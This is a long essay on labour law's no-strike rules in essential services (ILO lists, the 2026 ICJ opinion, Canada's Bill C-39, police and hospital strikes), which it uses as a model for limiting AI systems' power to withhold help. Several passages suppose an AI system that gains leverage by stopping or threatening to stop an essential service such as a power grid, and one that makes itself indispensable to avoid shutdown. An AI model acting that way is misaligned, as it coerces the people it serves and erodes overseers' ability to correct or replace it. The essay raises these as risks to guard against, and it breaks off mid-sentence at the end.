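# No-strike rules in essential services as a model for limiting the power of AI systems to withhold help

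## Strikes, refusals and bargaining power

Many countries forbid or limit strikes by workers whose absence would put lives at risk, such as police officers, nurses and air traffic controllers. Under these no-strike rules, workers usually give up the power to stop work in exchange for having a neutral party settle their pay and conditions when negotiation fails. If hospitals, power grids and governments come to depend on artificial intelligence (AI), an AI system or the company that runs it could gain power over people merely by withholding the system's work. Whether a similar exchange would suit AI depends on what a strike is and why stopping work gives anyone power.

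### What counts as a strike

The International Court of Justice gave the most authoritative recent definition of a strike in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), an advisory opinion that found a right to strike in a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. The Court said the word generally means a deliberate, temporary stoppage or slowdown of work by one or more groups of workers, intended to enforce or resist demands or to express or support grievances.

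The stoppage has to be temporary because strikers mean to come back. A nurse on strike is trying to change the terms of the job, whereas a nurse who resigns has left it. Bogg (2026), in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, notes that the word "slowdown" extends the definition to action short of a full stoppage, so staff who agree to work at half speed are also on strike. Bogg also notes that the definition pairs "enforcing" with "resisting", so it covers workers who stop work to block a pay cut as well as those who stop to win a rise.

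Lawyers often define a strike by its use as leverage, meaning the power to win concessions that comes from being able to make the other side worse off by withholding something. Reddy (2021), in *There Is No Such Thing as an Illegal Strike*, starts from a definition of this kind, in which workers collectively and temporarily refuse to work, usually to change what their employer does. Reddy's main argument is that strikes are also political protest. In May 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, bus drivers in the city refused to carry arrested protesters to jail. In a petition, they wrote of keeping their labour out of the police response. Their union's president defended them on narrower ground, the right to refuse unsafe work during the pandemic. This choice mattered because American labour law does not treat a refusal of seriously dangerous work as an improper stoppage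 or as insubordination.

Whether bus drivers strike for higher pay, stop work in protest or refuse to drive for safety reasons, the bus does not leave the depot. The refusals differ in their reasons and in whether they come with a demand. Anyone writing a rule against withholding work has to decide how much to take these differences into account.

The employer's counterpart to the strike is the lockout, a refusal to let employees work during a dispute. A neutral third party can also intervene. In conciliation, it helps the two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one. In arbitration, it makes a decision that binds both sides.

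### Why stopping work gives power

A strike can win workers concessions even though it costs them their wages. The standard explanation in the economic theory of bargaining is that each side's share of an agreement depends on its fallback, meaning how it would fare without the agreement. The side with more to lose from a breakdown has to give more to avoid it.

Chen (2008), in *Bargaining*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the usual formula. Take what cooperation is worth in total and subtract both fallbacks. The remainder is the gain from agreement. Each side then receives its own fallback plus a share of that gain, and if the two split the gain equally:

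**own share = own fallback + ½ × (total value − own fallback − other side's fallback)**

Suppose a city and its ambulance crews produce a service worth 100 in total, on a scale that measures both sides' interests. During a stoppage the crews earn nothing and spend nothing, so their fallback is 0. The city's fallback is −60, because the harm of having no ambulances far outweighs the money it saves. The gain from agreement is therefore 100 − 0 − (−60) = 160. Splitting that equally gives each side 80 more than its fallback, so the crews get 0 + 80 = 80 and the city gets −60 + 80 = 20.

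Now suppose the city has standby capacity, meaning people or systems that can take over when the usual provider stops, such as army medics or crews on loan from the next county. If this raises the city's fallback to 40, the gain from agreement shrinks to 60. The crews get half of that gain, which is 30, and the city gets the other half plus its fallback, which is 70.

| City's fallback | Gain from agreement | Crews get | City gets |
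|---|---|---|---|
| −60 (no cover) | 160 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 (partial cover) | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 100 (full cover) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The crews do the same work in every row, and cooperation is always worth 100. Only the consequences of a stoppage differ, and each point added to the city's fallback moves half a point from the crews to the city. This happens without a strike, because in the model both sides see what a stoppage would do and settle at once. The army medics can therefore gain the city 50 points without being deployed.

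The formula also applies to the union. If a union fund pays the crews 20 during a stoppage and the city has no cover, the crews' share rises from 80 to 90. But strike funds can run out, and Barth's *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining* (1991) models a union whose strike pay lasts for a fixed number of rounds. When the workers' best alternative elsewhere was neither very good nor very bad, the agreed wage was a weighted average of the value of that alternative and the wage that endless strike pay would have won. The longer the fund could last, the closer the agreed wage came to the wage under endless strike pay. Presumably the length of cover matters for standby crews too, so the city would gain more from medics who can cover a year than from those who can cover only a fortnight.

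It also matters what kind of alternative the city has. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, separate what each side receives while a dispute goes on from what it could get by walking away for good. In a strike the first of these is the fallback. The second has no effect at all unless it beats the bargain already in prospect. Suppose the city has no cover during a stoppage but could dismiss its crews and sign with a private contractor. If that would leave the city with 10, the threat is empty, because the city already expects 20, and the split stays at 80 to 20. If it would leave the city with 40, the crews must match it, and they end up with 60. That is twice the 30 they would get if the city could call on the same 40 during the strike itself. So the figures in the table's second row hold only for standby capacity that works while the dispute is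 still running. (Binmore and colleagues warn that a rival model, by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, reaches strikingly different conclusions about outside alternatives, so this part of the theory is less settled than the rest.)

The simple formula assumes, among other things, that one side can transfer gains to the other without loss, as if they were money. This is a strong assumption when part of the −60 consists of deaths.

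The equal split is an assumption too. Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that the two classic papers on bargaining justify it differently. John Nash in 1950 derived it from general principles that a reasonable solution should satisfy. Ariel Rubinstein in 1982 derived it from a game in which two players take turns making offers and both lose from delay. Rasmusen's own model gives a smaller share to whichever side is more averse to risk. Impatience has a similar effect in Rubinstein's game. When offers follow each other quickly, a side's share of the gain equals the other side's rate of impatience divided by the sum of the two rates. A city three times as impatient as its crews would therefore concede three quarters of the gain. With no cover, that is 120 out of 160, which leaves the city at −20. The city would accept this loss because the stoppage would be worse.

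In the model, both sides read the same figures correctly, so nobody strikes. Chen attributes delays such as real strikes to missing information and to the wish to build a reputation. A threat also has to be believable. Binmore and colleagues, following the economist Thomas Schelling, argue that the other side can dismiss a threat unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. If crews with no savings announce an indefinite strike, the city may simply wait.

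Dasgupta and Maskin (2007) observe in *Bargaining and Destructive Power* that in the standard models, a bargainer has power only through the threat that no deal will occur. They study the cases those models omit, in which a party actively destroys something the other side values. Their extreme example is a terrorist who kills a hostage when a deadline passes. Their labour example, in which a union stops maintaining the firm's equipment during negotiations, is much closer to ordinary withholding. As the machines decay, management can no longer get the outcomes it liked best. The damage lasts after the workers return, even though they only left a job undone.

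### The question about AI systems

Rules for AI systems have tended to focus on harmful acts. One example is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. The January 2026 version includes a short list of "hard constraints", things Claude must never do, such as helping with a bioweapons attack. These constraints restrict only Claude's own actions and do not oblige it to prevent such attacks by others. Anthropic wanted it always to be possible to obey every constraint at once, and it acknowledges that refusing or staying passive therefore never violates any of them. It adds that refusal can still conflict with the other values it hopes Claude will have, and that too much caution has serious downsides. It leaves those matters mostly to Claude's judgment.

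This design is a sensible safeguard against weapons and sabotage, but it was not built to limit leverage and does nothing to limit it. For example, an AI system might balance supply and demand on a regional power grid when nobody else can do the job any more. Without attacking the grid, the system could stop running it or let people know that it might. If rules against causing harm cover only acts, the system would have broken none of them, yet the region would be in the same position as the city with no ambulances. D'Alessandro (2024) gives a more general reason for doubt in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. Teaching an AI system moral duties and prohibitions seems attractive because they commit it to avoiding harm, but D'Alessandro argues that the link between this training and safe behaviour is weaker than many had hoped.

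The grid example is hypothetical, but writers on AI risk already worry about this kind of dependence. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off, yet have to keep it running because it has no workable alternative. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports a further concern that an AI system might deliberately make itself indispensable by working its way into essential functions such as power grids, so that people become less able to shut it down. In the formula's terms, both papers describe a decline in the human side's fallback. This can happen without anyone planning it, as staff delegate work to the system and forget how to do it themselves.

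The first question is whether AI systems that people cannot do without should be under something like a no-strike rule, which would require them to keep an essential service running, or at least never to withhold it to get something. If they should, the second question is what would have to accompany the rule.

Labour law is a natural place to look for ways to limit AI systems' power to withhold help, because it has long treated withholding work as a danger in itself. Lawmakers have had to decide which services are too important to stop and what workers should receive for giving up the right to strike. Some of those workers struck anyway, and others slowed down or called in sick, so there is a record of how such rules fail.

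The comparison is still open to dispute. The Court described the strike as one of the main ways workers promote their interests and improve their conditions, and arbitration usually replaces it to make up for the loss. It is far from clear that an AI system has interests of that kind. If it has none, a ban on withholding help takes nothing from it, and there is no loss to compensate.

A flat duty to work could also do harm. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some orders, even from Anthropic. People who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands", able to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A rule against all refusals would remove that check. A workable rule would have to distinguish such a refusal from refusing until a demand is met, as the law in Minneapolis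 had to distinguish a safety refusal from a strike.

The ambulance example also suggests an alternative to a ban, since standby capacity cut the crews' share from 80 to 30 without forbidding them anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends much the same for AI: independent fallback systems, people who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for the changeover.

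## Which services count as essential in international labour law

Ambulance crews are an easy case for a no-strike rule, because people die when ambulances stop. Most services are harder to classify. A port strike can cost a country a great deal without injuring anyone, and a refuse strike that is only unpleasant at first may spread disease if it lasts for weeks. Governments are poor judges of these cases, since they employ many of the workers and voters blame them when a service stops. For decades the committees that supervise the ILO's treaties have tried to keep the category of essential services small. Anyone who wants a no-strike rule for AI systems must also decide which systems it should cover.

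### From a principle to a test

The doctrine began with a complaint about Jamaica, then a British colony. The ILO had set up its Committee on Freedom of Association in 1951 to examine complaints that governments were violating trade union rights. In the Jamaican case, in 1952, the Committee called the right to strike an essential part of those rights. The International Court of Justice notes in its 2026 opinion that the Committee did not yet connect this right with Convention No. 87, the ILO's 1948 treaty on freedom of association. The complaint had arisen under a separate treaty on colonial territories.

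A second body, the Committee of Experts, gradually linked the right to strike to Convention No. 87. The Committee now consists of 20 specialists who review governments' reports on how they apply ILO treaties. In 1959 the Experts wrote that a ban on strikes might conflict with the Convention, and by 1992 they had concluded that Article 3, which lets unions organise their own activities, covers strikes. To limit the right, they had already defined essential services in the strict sense in 1983 as those whose interruption would endanger the life, personal safety or health of all or part of the population. The Committee on Freedom of Association soon adopted the same definition.

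The ILO's *Freedom of Association*, a 2006 digest of decisions by its Committee on Freedom of Association, shows how the Committee turned the definition into a test. A government may ban a strike in an essential service only if there is a "clear and imminent threat" to life, personal safety or health. Even then, it must give the workers compensatory guarantees, chiefly impartial conciliation and binding arbitration. Because the threat must be imminent, some serious harms don't qualify. The Committee refused, for example, to accept the long-term consequences of teachers' strikes as a reason for banning them. But the threat need only affect part of the population, so a danger to dialysis patients alone would presumably be enough.

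The Committee accepts two other grounds for a ban, neither of which depends on this test. One covers public servants who exercise authority in the name of the state, such as judges and court officials. It also covers customs officers, although closing a customs post seldom endangers anyone. The reason seems to be that a state cannot let its authority lapse during a pay dispute. Governments could stretch this ground to cover all public employees, so the Committee reads it narrowly. Staff of state-owned commercial companies keep the right to strike unless a stoppage would endanger people. Teachers also keep it, even where they are civil servants, though head teachers and their deputies can lose it.

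The other ground is an acute national emergency. Only such an emergency can justify a general ban on strikes, and only for a limited time.

One passage in the digest is looser than the rest, allowing restrictions in the public service or in essential services where a strike could cause "serious hardship to the national community". Hardship is a much weaker test than a threat to life, and almost any long rail strike would meet it. The passage still applies only to the public service and essential services, so it matters a good deal who decides what those are.

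### Two lists

The Committee works from complaints, so its lists of essential and non-essential services record the disputes that happened to reach it. That is why pleasure parks, the Mint and a mineral water bottling company each have an entry. Hospitals, fire services, prisons, the police and the armed forces are on the essential list, as most people would expect. The other list includes ports, railways, banks, hotels, construction, mining and car factories. The surprises come from services that seem closely related and yet fall on different sides:

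| Essential | Not essential |
|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Airline pilots |
| Telephones | Post, radio and television |
| Electricity | Petroleum, and the production and transport of fuel |
| Water supply | Mineral water bottling |
| School meals and school cleaning | Teaching |

The digest gives no reasons for individual entries, so any explanation is partly guesswork. When pilots strike, aircraft stay on the ground and passengers are stranded but safe. Controllers look after aircraft already in the air, so a sudden walkout could put lives at risk at once. The Committee applies the same rule to controllers' go-slows and sick-outs. Advance notice narrows the difference between the two jobs. With a week's notice of a controllers' strike, airlines could ground their fleets just as they would for a pilots' strike. The flights nobody can cancel, such as medical evacuations, would remain,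 and those need a pilot as much as a controller.

Telephone services are presumably listed as essential because people use them to call ambulances and fire engines, whereas letters are usually less urgent. They have been listed since at least the digest's 1996 edition, when callers in many countries depended on a single landline company. Where several mobile networks compete, a strike at one of them might not endanger anyone. Neither list mentions internet services.

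Fuel and food supply are the hardest entries on the non-essential list to square with the test, because people cannot live long without them. They are probably listed there because a strike takes time to endanger anyone. Filling stations and kitchen cupboards hold stocks, and shoppers can go to another store, whereas a home ventilator stops soon after the power fails. School meals may be an exception because some children have no other proper meal that day.

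If this reading is right, whether a service is listed as essential depends on how soon people would come to physical harm without it and whether anyone else could provide the service in the meantime. In the bargaining example, this standby capacity reduced the ambulance crews' share. A service could therefore leave the list without any change in the work because a substitute had appeared, or join it because the substitutes had gone. The worry about AI systems that nobody can replace is that they fit the second case.

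An AI system would presumably have the same status as the service it runs. On these lists, a system that balances a power grid would count as essential, and one that handles a bank's payments would not. The only computing entry on either list, computer services for collecting excise duties and taxes, is classed as non-essential.

### Where the category stops

The Committee treats the lists as a guide, because a service's status depends heavily on conditions in the country concerned. A ferry service, for example, may be essential where it is the only way to reach a hospital. Status can also change during a strike. Refuse collection is normally non-essential, but the Committee accepts that it might become essential if a strike lasts long enough, or spreads widely enough, to endanger health. This limits the danger that strikers may create, since refuse collectors gain leverage as rubbish piles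 up but can lose the right to strike at about the point where it starts to make people ill.

Economic damage does not make a service essential, however large it is. In a case where it also ruled on ports, the Committee called the effects of strikes on trade and commerce regrettable but held that they were not enough by themselves. Otherwise, it reasoned, governments could obstruct a broad range of legitimate strikes. Since strikes work by causing economic harm, prohibiting that harm would come close to banning strikes altogether. The doctrine therefore leaves many workers with a great deal of leverage. Dockers can strike even if they hold up a country's exports, while hospital nurses may be barred from striking even though they have far less effect on the economy.

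This significantly limits the rule's use as a model for AI. An AI company or system that could shut down a country's payments or logistics would have enormous power over that country's government, but the ILO test would cover a stoppage only if it went on to threaten people's lives or health.

Not everyone who works in an essential service loses the right to strike. The Committee held that hospital labourers and gardeners should keep it, since patients are not in danger when they stop work. The restriction should therefore depend on the effect of a particular worker's absence. A ban on strikes by all hospital staff is simpler to write and enforce, but it takes the right from people whose absence threatens no one. By the same reasoning, rules for AI systems would treat one that monitors patients differently from one that schedules the hospital's meetings, even if the same company supplied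 both.

The Committee thinks an independent body that all parties trust, not the government, should have the power to suspend a strike on grounds of national security or public health. In public services the government is often the employer, so a minister who can end a strike by declaring it dangerous has the power to settle a dispute to which the minister is a party. The Committee does not object when a government asks a court for an injunction that temporarily halts a public-sector strike, which requires the government to persuade a judge.

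### The employers' challenge and the Court's answer

Convention No. 87 does not mention a right to strike. From 1989, employers' representatives at the ILO made this central to a long campaign in which they questioned whether the Convention protected strikes at all and denied that the Experts had any authority to interpret it.

In 2012 the dispute brought part of the ILO's supervisory system to a halt. Every year a committee of government, employer and worker delegates chooses a list of countries that may have broken ILO treaties to discuss one by one. That year the employers refused to discuss any case that concerned Convention No. 87 or referred to a right to strike, and called the Experts' comments on the subject illegitimate. The two sides could not agree on a list, so the committee discussed no cases.

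A year later they argued that the Experts could not claim the power to interpret the ILO's treaties, because the ILO's constitution gives that power to the International Court of Justice. They asked for the Experts' reports to state that the Experts' views did not bind the countries that had ratified the treaties. They also had some success in practice, because the conference committee has omitted the right to strike from its conclusions on individual countries since 2012.

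The lists of essential services were somewhat less open to this attack because they came from the Committee on Freedom of Association. Employers hold a third of its 18 seats, and in 1952 it had called the right to strike essential without relying on Convention No. 87.

After further talks failed, the ILO's Governing Body took the question to the Court in November 2023. On 21 May 2026 the Court answered, by ten votes to four, that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. It began with the text of Article 3, which gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", and Article 10, which describes those organisations as existing to further and defend their members' interests. A strike is an activity with that purpose, so the Court found that it could fall within the ordinary meaning of these articles. Nothing else in the treaty excluded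 it. The Convention lets states decide how far its guarantees apply to the police and the armed forces, but has no similar exception for strikes.

The Court then considered two United Nations human rights treaties that most parties to Convention No. 87 have also joined. One of them, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, explicitly mentions the right to strike. Some parties to the Convention had never joined these treaties or had made reservations about the strike clause, but the Court observed that even these parties had not objected to the view that Convention No. 87 protects the right.

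The Court's own reasoning shows that the argument was weakest on state practice and drafting history. A significant majority of the countries bound by the Convention had accepted the supervisory bodies' reading of it, but a number had contested it. The Court therefore could not treat state practice as an agreement among the states, and used it only to confirm a conclusion it had reached by other means. Some participants wanted the Court to give the drafting history special weight, because employers and workers negotiate ILO treaties alongside governments. The Court declined, and also found the records inconclusive, since the drafters seem to have talked mainly about strikes by public officials.

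The opinion does not change the essential-services test. In July 2023 the workers' group had proposed a second question, on whether the Experts were competent to derive a right to strike from the Convention and to specify its scope and limits. The Governing Body left this question out of the version it adopted. Some participants told the Court that the remaining question was too narrow to resolve the real dispute. The Court refused to restore a question that the Governing Body had deliberately dropped, and it made no finding on the content or scope of the right or the conditions for using it.

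A government that bans rail strikes can therefore accept the ruling and still argue that the Convention permits its ban. However, the Court said it could give "great weight" to the pronouncements of the ILO's supervisory bodies. It said this about whether the right to strike exists, but unions will surely cite the phrase in disputes over its limits.

### Pressure to widen the category in Canada

In recent disputes, Canada's government has restricted strikes well beyond the services on the ILO's lists without declaring any new service essential. Section 107 of the Canada Labour Code allows the federal labour minister to take steps that seem likely to secure industrial peace, and to give directions to the Canada Industrial Relations Board, an independent tribunal. Successive ministers have used it to send strikers back to work and impose binding arbitration.

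The railway dispute of August 2024 is the clearest example. Early that month the board found that a stoppage at the country's two main freight railways would not create an immediate and serious danger to public health or safety. This is the Code's test for services that must continue during a strike, and it is close to the ILO's. When the companies locked out their workers two weeks later, the minister used section 107 within a day to get the trains moving again, overriding the practical effect of the independent board's finding.

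Orders followed at several ports in November 2024, at the post office that December and at Air Canada in August 2025. The airline's flight attendants defied the order to return and reached a deal within days. The ILO digest lists railways, ports, postal services and transport generally as non-essential. In May 2026, the New Democratic MP Leah Gazan moved a bill to repeal section 107. She said the section had been used eight times in two years and argued that each use had violated the constitution (openparliament.ca, *An Act to amend the Canada Labour Code*, 2026).

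The Liberal government decided to rewrite it, and on 21 September 2026 introduced Bill C-39, the Building Canada Strong Act, a very large bill that deals mainly with faster approval of pipelines and other major projects. Its labour clauses would spell out the minister's power to end work stoppages in designated sectors, such as ports and railways, when the national interest is at stake, according to the Canadian Press in *Labour group says Bill C-39 changes fail to protect workers...* (2026).

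Jobs Minister Patty Hajdu presented the clauses as new conditions that restrain a power ministers already have (Canadian Press, *Proposed labour law changes put 'national interest' as condition to end strikes*, 2026). She also argued that the changes, which include a new special mediator, would bring "sunlight" to collective bargaining (Canadian Press, *Labour law changes would bring 'sunlight' to collective bargaining*, 2026). The government maintains that the bill does not restrict the right to strike at all, but labour leaders dispute this (Global News, *Why a plan to end strikes impacting 'national interest' is drawing criticism*). The government also defends the bill on economic grounds, promising more investment, more efficient movement of goods and a modern framework for labour relations (Government of Canada, *Bill C-39 Introduction*, 2026). Employers' groups welcomed the labour changes,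 though some said they wanted the government to go further (Canadian Press, *Employer groups encouraged by Ottawa's labour law changes*, 2026).

Unions read the same clauses as an expansion. The Canadian Labour Congress, the country's main union federation, objected in a 3 December statement, *House Passes Bill C-39 Over Public Outcry* (2026), that a minister could invoke the national interest without meaningful limits or an actual emergency. It also accused the government of breaching Convention No. 87.

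Both descriptions are partly right. Section 107 currently sets hardly any threshold, so a requirement to show a national interest would narrow it on paper. But the use of the section to end strikes is legally contested, and a statute that expressly authorises the practice would give it a firmer legal basis. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the constitution protects a right to strike, and struck down a Saskatchewan law that let public employers decide which of their staff were essential without adequate independent review. Union and employer lawyers disagree about whether Bill C-39 would survive a similar challenge, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal change in right to strike splits labour bar* (2026).

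The bill looks weak under the ILO's case law. "National interest" can include the economic losses that the Committee refused to count, and a minister judges it. When a long strike in a non-essential service threatens an acute national crisis, the Committee suggests a minimum service, in which part of the operation keeps running during the strike. Trains carrying medical supplies or water-treatment chemicals might then run while grain and cars wait. The government could answer that Canada depends unusually heavily on a few railways and ports, and the Committee does allow for national circumstances. That answer is less convincing because the board examined a national rail stoppage in 2024 and found no serious danger to the public.

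In November a House of Commons committee amended the bill to require Parliament to study and debate each use of the power afterwards. Siobhan Vipond of the Canadian Labour Congress told the Canadian Press that a review held after a minister had ended a strike would do nothing for the workers on the picket line. Vipond also pointed out that Parliament can already end a particular strike by passing a back-to-work law. This is harder than issuing a ministerial order because the government must first win a vote, but Parliament is still not the independent body the ILO has in mind.

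The House passed the bill on 3 December by 169 votes to 153, with every opposition party against it, as Powless reported in *CP NewsAlert* (2026). It is now before the Senate, according to Serapio's *‘Significant reservations’* (2026).

In Global News' *Bill C-39 will soon be law*, union leaders' main practical fear is that writing the power into law will weaken their bargaining leverage. The bargaining model supports this fear, since a railway that expects the minister to end any strike within days has little to lose from one and can offer its workers less.

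## Police, health workers and air traffic controllers

Police, hospital staff and air traffic controllers are all on the ILO's list of essential services, but governments have different reasons for restricting each group. Police officers exercise the state's power to use force. Patients can die when doctors and nurses stop work. Controllers are hard to replace at short notice, although a strike with proper warning mostly delays travellers and costs them money. These reasons call for different rules, and only some of the reasons depend on evidence of harm.

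### Police

On 9 September 1919, 1,117 of Boston's 1,544 police officers went on strike. Their pay had fallen far behind wartime prices, but the immediate cause was a dispute over their union. They had joined the American Federation of Labor, and the police commissioner, Edwin Curtis, had suspended 19 of them for it. Curtis thought an officer could not be loyal both to the city and to a national labour movement whose picket lines he might have to police.

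Looting and rioting began that evening. The city had arranged replacements, but Curtis's volunteers did not go on duty until the next morning, and more than half of the hundred state park police assigned to help refused to take the strikers' places. Governor Calvin Coolidge then sent in the State Guard, which restored order within days. By most counts eight or nine people died, several of them shot by guardsmen.

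Curtis never took the strikers back. He hired a new force, mostly war veterans, and the city gave them higher pay and free uniforms, much of what the strikers had wanted. Coolidge told the AFL's president that there was "no right to strike against the public safety", and the remark made him famous enough to become vice-president. The AFL gave up organising police officers for about two decades.

A government can send police to enforce a court order against striking dockers, but it has few people to send against striking police. A police force that can win concessions by refusing to work is also close to choosing which laws it will enforce. These are better reasons for a ban than the violence during the Boston police strike, which people often cite as proof that police must never strike. Much of that violence happened on a night when the authorities knew a strike was coming and had almost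 nobody on the streets.

Article 9 of Convention No. 87 makes an exception for the police and armed forces. It allows governments to forbid police unions as well as police strikes, without having to show that a stoppage would endanger anyone.

Nearly all German police officers are *Beamte*, civil servants with a special legal status who may not strike. Novitz (2017), in *The Restricted Right to Strike*, describes the justification as an exchange. *Beamte* swear an oath of allegiance, which they may not break by taking industrial action, and in return they get job security and pension benefits. They can still join unions, and Germany's Constitutional Court has struck down pay scales that it found too low.

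The ILO's Committee of Experts objects to the breadth of Germany's ban on strikes by *Beamte* (career civil servants), since many of them, such as teachers, do not exercise state authority as the ILO defines it. Some *Beamte* kept their status, and remained under the ban, even after the government privatised the enterprises they worked for. The European Court of Human Rights, however, upheld the ban for teachers in 2023. The two bodies disagree little about banning strikes by the police.

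The police argument would apply to an AI system that issued fines or decided whom to detain, even if human officers could take over its work within the hour. The objection is to anyone using the state's authority as a bargaining chip, however easy they are to replace. (Whether the system should refuse an unlawful order is a separate matter.)

### Health workers

A government that wants to prevent deaths during hospital strikes can forbid health workers to strike, or it can let them strike on condition that emergency care continues. The United States has moved from something near the first approach towards the second. In 1947 Congress excluded nonprofit hospitals from the federal law that protects unions, partly because it feared that strikes would interrupt care. It brought them under the law in 1974 but required unions to announce strikes ten days ahead, which gives hospitals time to postpone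 operations and find replacement staff.

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) also relies on emergency cover. During its recent strikes, staff who were not striking often moved into emergency departments, and hospitals postponed routine work. About a million appointments were lost between February 2022 and January 2024, according to *Evaluating the impact of NHS strikes on patient flow through emergency departments*. Emergency cover therefore shifts much of the harm from emergency patients to people waiting for routine treatment, such as hip replacements. Strikers still have some leverage, because cancelled operations cost money and annoy voters.

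Whether such strikes kill people is disputed. The best-known evidence that they do is *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2010), which studied 50 nurses' strikes at 43 hospitals in New York State between 1983 and 2004. It compared patients admitted during a strike with patients admitted to the same hospital at other times, and used other hospitals in the region to account for area-wide changes such as a bad flu season. Normally about 1.86% of patients died in hospital within ten days of admission. During strikes the rate was 0.36 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 19.4%, and readmissions within 30 days rose by 6.5%. The paper estimated 138 extra deaths among the 38,228 patients admitted during the strikes. The journal version (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) reported slightly smaller increases, 18.3% for deaths and 5.7% for readmissions.

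Gruber and Kleiner found few signs that only the sickest patients came in during the strikes, although admissions fell. Patients' age and measured illness hardly changed, and death rates at neighbouring hospitals did not fall, though they might have if healthier patients had gone there instead. The increase was also clearest among patients whose conditions needed the most nursing.

In 13 of the strikes, hospitals hired replacement nurses and admitted about as many patients as usual. In the other strikes, admissions fell by more than half. Yet death rates rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 0.31 points with replacements and 0.35 without.

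Reviews that combine many studies are more reassuring. *The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality* (Essex, Weldon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies of deaths in hospital, eight of them about doctors' strikes. Patients were 9% less likely to die during a strike, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 37% less likely to 31% more likely. The New York result falls well inside that range. Essex and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, yet concluded that health workers can strike safely as far as deaths are concerned. Their data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a substantial rise in deaths. *The impact of strike action on patient morbidity* (Essex, Milligan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 15 studies of outcomes other than death and found mostly neutral or mixed effects.

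### Why the studies disagree

Part of the explanation is that senior doctors can often take over when junior doctors strike. In April 2016 England's junior doctors withdrew from emergency care for the first time, and consultants, the senior specialists, covered for them. Simple comparisons of strike days with ordinary days were unreliable because emergency patients on strike days were younger. *The effects of doctor strikes on patient outcomes* (Stoye and Warner, 2023) therefore compared hospitals that relied heavily on junior doctors with hospitals that had more consultants. Emergency patients at the hospitals that relied heavily on junior doctors were no more likely to die or be readmitted.

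Within that average, Black patients at the more exposed hospitals had higher readmission rates relative to white patients, and Stoye and Warner could not establish why. In an article for the IFS, a British economic research institute, they also warned against assuming that hospitals would cope as well in 2023, when waiting lists were longer and other staff were also striking.

Nurses are harder to cover for, because a hospital has no large reserve of senior nurses to replace those on the wards. This may be why the New York results look worse than the English ones. Essex and colleagues found no significant difference between professions, but they had only three studies of nurses' strikes.

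The effects of a strike also depend on whether patients can get care elsewhere. Essex and colleagues describe a 20-day doctors' strike in a South African province in 2010 that left only one hospital providing emergency services. At the hospital studied, deaths rose as a share of admissions. *Disruptions to health care quality and early child health outcomes* (Friedman and Keats, 2019) examined 32 local strikes by health workers in Kenya between 1995 and 2014. When a major hospital in a county had a strike, babies born in the county that month were 54% more likely to die in their first month of life, an increase of 15 deaths per 1,000 births. Home births did not clearly increase, so mothers seem to have kept going to short-staffed hospitals or switched to others that may have been overcrowded. The published version (Friedman, Keats and Mutua, 2022) also found more deaths among newborns.

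Another study, of six strikes in Kilifi on the Kenyan coast, found no obvious change in overall mortality. Both results could be true, because the Kilifi figures covered people of all ages and an effect limited to newborns might not have shown up.

Whether a strike appears to raise or lower mortality can depend on the measure used. During a two-week strike in Mombasa in 2014, deaths at the main hospital fell by 37.5%, but attendance fell by 67.2%, so deaths per patient nearly doubled. Care may have been worse, or only very ill people may have come, and nobody knows what happened to those who stayed away. Researchers at Imperial College London think hospital mortality is probably the least sensitive measure of harm from strikes, partly because deaths from poor care may not show up immediately.

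Many studies were also too small. A simple comparison needs roughly 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase like New York's. One study in the pooled analysis covered a five-day nurses' strike at a Boston emergency department that sees about 46,000 patients a year, or some 630 in five days. It found no significant change in mortality, but it was very unlikely to detect an increase as large as New York's.

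South Korea offers a larger test. In February 2024 more than 90% of trainee doctors at its teaching hospitals resigned in protest at a plan to admit more medical students. These were legally resignations, but most trainees vowed to stay away until the government dropped its reforms, so the action worked much like a strike. *The association of nationwide trainee doctor mass resignations in South Korea* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital on Jeju Island that lost all 16 interns and 67 of its 68 residents. The hospital admitted about nine fewer patients a day than expected, and its death rate did not change significantly. But the margin of error was about one death per hundred admissions in either direction, nearly three times the New York effect.

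The evidence favours requiring cover during strikes over banning strikes by all health workers. Researchers have found little sign of extra deaths where senior doctors can take over. A restriction is easier to defend where cover is poor, as in Kenya, or only seems adequate, as in New York. Gruber and Kleiner also cite research that found lower heart-attack mortality in unionised hospitals, so a ban that weakens unions might harm patients in the long run.

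Governments can also abuse the power to order people back to work. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the decree gave striking or absent medical staff 48 hours to return or face punishment. Huh (2025) points out in *Halted medical education and medical residents' training in Korea* that no medical professionals were on strike at the time. The National Assembly rejected martial law the next day.

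### Air traffic controllers

American controllers work for the federal government, which forbids all its employees to strike and in 1981 dismissed thousands of controllers who did so. Every European Union member state recognises controllers' right to strike, although most attach conditions. The European Commission's *Practices favouring Air Traffic Management Service Continuity* (2017) counted 375 days of strikes in the then 28 member states from 2004 to 2016. France accounted for 254 of those days, and fifteen countries had none.

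Controllers are hard to replace because they train on a particular block of airspace and get to know its traffic. Europe is already short of them, and governments are reluctant to let a neighbour's controllers manage their airspace. During a strike, the control centre therefore closes parts of its airspace and accepts fewer flights. This keeps aircraft safely apart, though the Commission warns that diverted traffic can overload neighbouring centres. Most of the damage is economic. A strike day typically led to several hundred cancelled flights, and the Commission put the total cost to airlines at more than €5.3 billion over the 13 years.

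Several countries require controllers to keep part of the service running. The rules vary a great deal, as do the results:

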